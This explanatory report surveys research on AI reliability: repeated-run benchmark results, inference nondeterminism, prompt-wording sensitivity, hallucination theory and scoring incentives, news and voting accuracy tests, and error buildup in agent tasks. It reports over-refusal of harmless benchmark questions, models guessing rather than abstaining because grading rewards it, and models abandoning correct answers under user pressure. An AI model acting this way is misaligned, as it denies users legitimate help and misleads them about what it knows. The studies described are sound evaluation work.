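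The same accuracy on a single run can go with a family score of 61%, 89% or 97%, depending on how failures cluster. Suppose a model always fails 3% of the prompts and always passes the rest, so it is right on 97% of runs. If the failing prompts are scattered at random, about 89% of families will contain none of them (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). If they are all in a few families, the figure is 97%.

Most of the clustering happens within single prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon gets all four runs of the same prompt right 93.8% of the time. If its failures on different prompts were independent, its family score would be 77.4%, which is close to the real 80.5% and far from 49%. So when Carbon fails a prompt, it tends to fail it again, but that failure is only weak evidence that it will fail a similar prompt.

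On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes passed. By contrast, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed about 73 of its 3,264 runs, mostly by failing the same dozen or so prompts repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more prompts at least once in four tries (98.4% versus 97.9%, well within the margin of error) but was less consistent from run to run. Astra is closer to Model A in the earlier example, and Sol to Model B.

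The researchers conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability. Eleven of the twelve best models could solve at least one prompt in every family. When one of the twelve failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts, often the same one that models from other companies failed. But this standard counts a model as capable if it succeeds once in 16 tries across four different prompts, which is a low bar. A model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures but gets the fourth wrong every time does seem to lack a capability, perhaps the ability to count overlapping mugs.

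### What do the models get wrong?

Of the 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers. In the rest, the model refused to answer, reached its length limit before answering, or hit a technical error. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusals count as failures because nothing in the questions is harmful.

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of one wrong answer from each model on each prompt it failed. By its labels, 73% of these wrong answers came from misreading an image. Models misjudged a position, a direction or a path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the prompts contain images, but images also seem harder than text. The nine best models score between 83% and 97% on text-only families, and between 64% and 89% on families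 with images.

Many of the mistakes are small. In 40% of the failed pairings, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched together on a ring.

Another 8% of wrong answers look more like a failure of attention. The model answers the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, when someone changes the key condition of a well-known riddle, the model gives the textbook solution to the original. In other cases it accepts a false premise. The smallest models also struggle to carry out simple procedures on text. In 42 of the 132 errors of this kind, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

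More reasoning helps with some of these problems. Most current models can write out their working before they answer, and developers can choose how much effort a model puts into this. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was lowered from high to low, its score on maths and step-by-step tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across all 18 models, extra effort added about 30 percentage points on logical deduction and 2 on counting objects. Reasoning presumably helps less on vision tasks because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the misreading.

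The benefit of more reasoning effort also varies between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score drops from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon scores about the same at both levels and uses less than a tenth of the text at the lower one. Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. A company that lowers the effort to save money could therefore lose a lot of reliability or almost none, and it will only find out by testing.

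### How do people compare?

Individual people answered the 136 final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. This slightly overstates human accuracy, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which seeds to keep. Each of the twelve best models still scored higher than that on a single run of the whole benchmark. People answered only the seeds, but this matters little because the models did about equally well on seeds and variants.

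People and models find different things difficult. On the 315 candidate seeds, people did worst on maths (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on vision (84%). Models did best on maths and worst on vision. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty, so people accept false premises too. Models did no better on the final seeds that all four people solved than on those that only three solved.

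The researchers did not give any person the same question repeatedly or a whole family of questions. A person who made random mistakes at the rate above would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. People may well do better, since someone who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next, but nobody measured this. The benchmark shows that models fail at things people find easy, but it cannot show that people are more reliable at them.

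### Why these are not everyday failure rates

The benchmark includes only seeds and variants that made at least one model fail. It excludes simple questions that every model on the panel kept getting right, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often a model fails an ordinary simple question. The real rate is probably much lower. The selection was hardest on the models used for it, which makes them look worse compared with later ones. None of the original five is among the 18 in the main results, and 16 of the 18 were released after the researchers finished collecting questions.

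The answer key may still contain mistakes. The audit removed almost half of the families that had passed the human test, which suggests that even simple questions are hard to write well. The 3% of wrong answers that Claude Fable 5.2 judged possibly correct come to about 0.3% of all runs. If those cases were spread evenly over the models, they would hardly affect the results for a model that fails a third of the time, but they would make up about an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures.

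Most of the pictures came from Google's image generator, and they may contain oddities that real photographs do not. A Google model also did the grading. If either favours Google's models, the effect cannot be large, because OpenAI's models took the top two places. Six runs per prompt are too few to reveal rare failures. A model that fails a prompt once in a hundred tries will pass all six runs 94% of the time.

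### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation between runs was deliberate, because the researchers kept each company's default settings, which sample tokens at random. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, because the server's batch size affects how the chips round their sums.

Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers on its own and then as part of a large batch, and the result changed. When it multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, the result was exactly the same each time. Thinking Machines concludes that parallel processing, a common explanation for the variation, is not the main cause. According to that explanation, a chip has many cores working at once, and adding up their results in the order they finish would make the rounding differ every time.

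The difference comes from how the software divides the work among cores. With a large batch, each core can do all the additions for its own part. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums between several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, but the content of other users' requests does not affect the answer.

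The fixed-order code splits sums the same way whatever the batch size. To add 1,000 numbers, the software might normally make four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and a different number of groups at a busier time. The fixed version always makes groups of 256, with the remaining 232 numbers in the last one. Giving up this flexibility slows matrix multiplication, one of the main operations, by about 20%.

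*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several models on several types of chip and found that rounding had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model was undecided. Long answers are more likely to be affected because they contain more tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, points out that reasoning models write a great deal before they answer, so an early difference has more room to grow. Keeping more digits reduces the effect of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing a model's numbers in 16 bits to save memory, but doing the calculations in 32 bits.

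People who use a model over the internet face further sources of variation. Successive requests may go to different chips, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated. Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. According to its documentation, DeepSeek does this with its reasoning model, R1. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, sent R1 the same question twice at temperature 0. Both responses reached the same correct value, but their working differed and one used about 13% more reasoning.

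The model itself may also change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether leading models could apply rules with exceptions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Six weeks later, several results did not repeat with the same prompts and test software, although no company had announced a new version. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of this, and a customer cannot easily distinguish it from a change to the model.

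A model's average score can stay about the same even when its results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements and succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three runs. But for ten of the requirements, the number of valid test cases varied between runs. This variation matters to anyone who depends on one of those ten requirements, though not to someone who only needs a good average.

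### Are models sensitive to wording, or is it the scoring?

Early research suggested that small changes in wording could have very large effects. *POSIX* (2024), which proposed a way to measure this, describes models as surprisingly sensitive even to minor spelling errors. The 76-point swing on LLaMA-2-13B mentioned earlier comes from the same period. Changing the answer labels in a set of science questions from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

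Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this came from how researchers scored the answers. Many multiple-choice tests count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write one. A change of format can shift those probabilities even if the model would have written the right answer. Other tests look for an exact phrase and reject correct answers that use different words.

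They gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates and scored the results both ways. On the science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an AI judge compared the model's written answers with the right ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. For maths problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent answers was about as stable as the AI judge, so good scoring reduces the variation with or without an AI judge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports this with a different method, which gives each option credit for its most probable paraphrase. On four large open models, this brought English and Spanish scores for the same tests closer together.

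AI judges can be sensitive to wording as well. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judges' instructions in four ways and found low agreement between the grades each wording produced. People who compared the instructions rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in meaning. Hua and colleagues' judge had a correct answer to compare responses with, which leaves less room for interpretation. When they switched to another company's judge, the science scores barely changed.

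Their results also include evidence for the other side. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, because of the template or chance. These changes largely cancel out in the average.

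*Same Question, Different Answers* found the same pattern in 13 models that wrote their answers freely, so the old multiple-choice scoring cannot be the cause. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by 5 percentage points or less, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across all the wordings. Wording may not explain all of these differences. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0 and attributed the remaining variation to wording, but hosted models also vary at temperature 0. People who checked the paraphrases agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, so a few did not.

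*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on logic puzzles. Adding irrelevant statements changed 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Nearly three in ten answers changed, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the changes nearly cancelled out.

Researchers have to run each wording of a prompt more than once to separate the effect of wording from chance. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that an AI judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so a simple count of disagreements mixes the two. *PRISM* (2026) measured both effects in AI systems that review scientific papers. The lists of small flaws that a system extracted with the original and reworded prompts overlapped by 0.75, while the lists from two runs of the original prompt overlapped by 0.68. Rewording therefore changed the lists no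 more than rerunning the same prompt did.

In other cases, wording clearly does affect the success rate. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions in several wordings, 100 times per wording. Starting with "Please answer" instead of "I order you to answer" raised its success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. These are the most extreme results among the 198 questions, but chance cannot produce gaps this large over 100 runs of each wording. Averaged over all the questions, politeness made no significant difference. A company therefore has little to gain from a general rule about politeness, but wording may matter a great deal for the question its customers ask most.

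GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones seem to cope better with some changes than with others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change:

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words and odd spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
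| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

These are the worst results of each type, so a typical change would do less harm. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat their estimate of the share of variation that comes from wording as an upper limit. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them easier for other models to read than paraphrases written by a person.

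Accuracy also depends on how deeply a question is reworded. Reordering the statements in the logic puzzles changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the statements as well, for example by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points. Neither change alters the answer, but the rewritten version takes more work to follow.

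It is unclear whether reasoning protects a model against typos. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its loss from typos only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite for GPT-5.4, whose thinking mode lost 14.7 points when the questions contained keyboard errors, the largest loss of any leading system it tested. That test used samples of 100 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

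These experiments don't include the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* does, but its variants often change the picture or the right answer as well as the wording, so a low family score could come from a harder picture as easily as from the wording.

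## Why do models state false things with confidence?

Models state falsehoods because they learn to produce plausible text and because the tests companies use to compare them reward guessing over admitting ignorance. This explanation of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

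In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, to give the day and month of Kalai's birthday only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

A model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a "base model". In post-training, the company turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in the collection is true.

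Their proof links producing a valid statement to recognising one. Any language model can also serve as a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and invalid otherwise. Its test is a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text and half are errors picked at random. The researchers prove that

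model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The cut-off for a "high enough" probability is 1/E.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model that has to name a date has no information favouring one date over another. Leaving aside 29 February, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is on the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. With δ at 0, the formula then implies that the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is consistent with the error rate of a model that picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

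If the model had learned the birthday, the classifier would make no mistakes and the formula would allow an error rate of 0. Spelling and grammar are closer to this case because, unlike birthdays, they follow patterns that a model can learn from examples.

The calibration term, δ, matters because a model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know". Such a model would predict text very badly, and its δ would be so large that the formula would not guarantee any errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

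Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that this is true only of base models, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their argument is correct but doesn't settle much, because people want models that can handle questions nobody anticipated. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

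### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a collection of text leaves out, using the facts that appear in it only once. Suppose a collection mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The chance that the next mention would concern somebody new is then about 200/1,000, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should hallucinate on such facts at least roughly this often.

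One-off facts matter to this result because a training text that contains many of them is probably missing many other facts. People often summarise the result as "models get one-off facts wrong", which is slightly misleading, because a model may have memorised every one-off fact in its training text.

The guarantee is also weaker for small training sets. The full formula subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, along with two smaller terms. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a well-calibrated model trained on a million examples is guaranteed to be wrong at least about 8% of the time. With a billion examples, the minimum is about 19%.

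The theory fits some errors better than others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear often in training text. Titles of books and articles also appear often, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They attribute counting errors to a similar mismatch between model and task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes the word in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. The theory can account for many kinds of error, but it predicts an error rate from the training text only for facts without a pattern.

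*Innovation* (2026) raises a problem with an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, which defined truth only by the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting researchers define which statements are errors. It still assumes error-free training text, but real text contains falsehoods that models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

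### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training should teach a model to decline to answer when it does not know. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, and even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 − 0.8L points on average, so abstaining is better whenever L is above 0.25. With a penalty of 1 point, the guess would lose 0.6 points on average. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

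Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows what this can hide. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
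| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini scores higher than the newer model on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The lead also does not show that o4-mini knows more, since the newer model could have closed the gap by guessing correctly on 4% of the questions it skipped.

This shows that guessing raises scores on such tests, but not how much of the guessing in today's models those tests cause. The scores of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that a company can train a model to abstain often if it accepts slightly lower accuracy.

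### How often do current models hallucinate?

Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models from 2025. They published each model's accuracy and its score after subtracting one point for each wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, and the other columns are calculated from it. The published scores are rounded, so the percentages are approximate.

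| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions it answered | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

AA-Omniscience, a separate test by the company Artificial Analysis, covers GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. This rate is calculated like the one in the last column of the table, so it does not mean that nine in ten answers were false. GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on about 5%. Neither set of results covers the models that led in late 2026,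 such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The table also shows that a model can answer more questions correctly and still be more prone to hallucinate. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5. On the questions it did not answer correctly, however, it almost always gave a wrong answer, while Claude abstained about half the time. The two models are about equally likely to give a false answer to a random SimpleQA question, but Gemini is about twice as likely to give one when the question is so obscure that neither model can answer it correctly.

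A new version of a model can even get worse on all three measures while learning more. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the old version knows 50 answers, guesses wrongly on 10 and abstains on 40. The new version knows 60 answers but guesses wrongly on the other 40, so it gives four times as many false answers.

Extra knowledge can also make it harder to judge when to abstain. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can easily answer "I don't know", whereas a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

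### Does it help to tell a model the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each benchmark question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The four models in the table abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

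The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject the method. When the penalty for errors was stated, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested. When errors carried no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

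Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they question a chatbot. A test that doesn't state the penalty is closer to ordinary use, and it could show whether a model can infer that an error about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a more basic problem in 12 versions of four small open models, which abstained more when given an explicit way to do so but not when the required confidence rose. When the prompt told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen. An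 evaluator who saw only the jump to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this result. In another experiment, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was right and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models may do better, since those Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

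Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the software uses the model's own assessment to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and withholds answers that fall below the threshold. This worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the adjustment came from the questions used in the test, but worse at 75% when it came from a different set of questions. A company that relied on this method would need to recheck it whenever its customers began asking about something new.

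Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Too large a reward can train a model to abstain too often. Moon cites other research in which such training produced a model that always abstained.

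### When a model knows the answer and still gets it wrong

A model can also give a false answer because a user pressures it, even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested eight small open models on questions that each model had already answered correctly in two different wordings. They then played a user who insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model and finally appealing to an authority. Each model adopted the wrong answer in between 52% and 96% of cases.

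Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, could often still give the right answer after it had given in to an argument. In 46 such cases, the researchers asked the question again and told the model to disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly 16 times with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 times when they replaced the argument with a neutral exchange. The other models they compared in this way did not show such a clear difference. Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar facts would not necessarily prevent this kind of error, because these facts were familiar.

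### Why rerunning a question can miss an error

Asking a model the same question twice reveals a guess only if the answers differ. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday will often give two different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did. But a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each wrong answer that a model gave at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 16 had the same meaning, they counted the error as self-consistent. The model could still answer differently in further samples. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time would repeat it in all 15 samples about 21% of the time.

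The researchers then tested a method that samples several answers and treats variation in their meaning as a sign of error. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between runs, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance.

The method could hardly have done better, because 16 identical wrong answers look the same as 16 identical right ones. It can score below 0.5 because a model's right answers sometimes vary a little between runs, while self-consistent errors by definition do not. When the right answers vary, the method rates the errors as safer. A majority vote also fails because it can't distinguish identical wrong answers from identical right ones.

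Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem. Among versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), errors that varied became much rarer with size, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. These are older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar pattern in *Humanity's First Exam*, where most of its failures came from the same dozen or so prompts.

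Self-consistent errors may also limit the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. In some cases two guesses may have happened to match, and in others the model may have wrongly judged that its two answers agreed. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, which probably removed many of its less stable guesses.

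Detecting a self-consistent error requires information from outside the model, such as an answer key, a reliable document or a calculator. A second model can also help. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues gave one model's answers to a second model and trained a detector on the internal activity of both. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested, though a second model helps less with errors that both models make.

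### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test assistants that can draw on current sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added editorial comment.

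The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), which includes missing sources and links that did not support the claim, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The journalists knew the subject matter well, but their employers have an interest in how AI companies use news, and some of the ratings involve judgement.

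The theory about one-off facts explains little here, because an assistant can have the right source and still misuse it. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Questions about changing events also led to errors. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

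The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra questions that individual broadcasters had added. In an earlier round that the BBC ran alone, they refused 3%. Over the same period, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests also fell, from 51% to 37%.

In a 2026 study, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The EBU's study used different questions and its 20% counts only significant problems, so the higher figure does not show that chatbots had become less accurate since then.

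### Questions about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

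Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

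NPR also ran its own test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates to consider. A chatbot that declines at first may therefore answer if the user persists.

Anthropic disputed the voting results for Claude. Part of the study used the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products on a model, and Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. If so, any missing safeguards made little difference, but the check was internal, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

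Meta and Google have made this objection before. In Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, their representatives responded to an earlier API test by saying they expected their consumer chatbots to better reflect their work on voter information. API results may understate how well a company's own chatbot performs, but they are relevant to anyone who uses a product built on that API, because the product may lack the company's consumer safeguards.

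## What goes wrong when models carry out long tasks?

In a long task, a model has more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more of its later work. It may misunderstand a request early and never correct itself, succeed on one run and fail on the next, or take an action that nobody can undo.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them. If a single error ruins the task, the agent will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

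A single error does not always ruin a task. An agent that enters 100 invoices with a 1% error rate will get all of them right only 37% of the time, but it will usually get at least 98 right. The 37% figure is a better measure of reliability for a task such as a long chain of sums, because each result depends on the earlier ones.

Recovery makes an even bigger difference. If the agent has a 50% chance of noticing and fixing an error at each later step, it will finish with no unfixed errors about 98% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. Irreversible errors, such as deleting a file with no backup, matter more as tasks get longer. If one error in ten is irreversible, the success rate falls to about 89% over 100 steps and 36% over 1,000.

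Dependence between steps can raise or lower an agent's success rate. It raises the rate when errors are concentrated in some tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. Clustered failures had the same effect in *Humanity's First Exam*, where every model passed all 16 runs more often than its average accuracy would suggest. Dependence lowers the success rate when an agent treats its own earlier mistake as a fact. If doing so cut its chance of correcting the mistake at each step from 50% to 5%, the 98% above would fall to about 83%.

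Real agents could fit any of these calculations. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long tasks as an open question, and note that existing benchmarks use tasks lasting only minutes.

### Fifteen models, run repeatedly

Researchers at Princeton University ran the most detailed study so far of how dependably agents work. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study does not cover the models that led in late 2026.

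The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which have short factual answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically get over 90% right. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They ran every question and task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.

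GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These scores fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. An accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5) gives that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks every time, failed two or three every time, and had mixed results on five. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers its consistency to 0.74.

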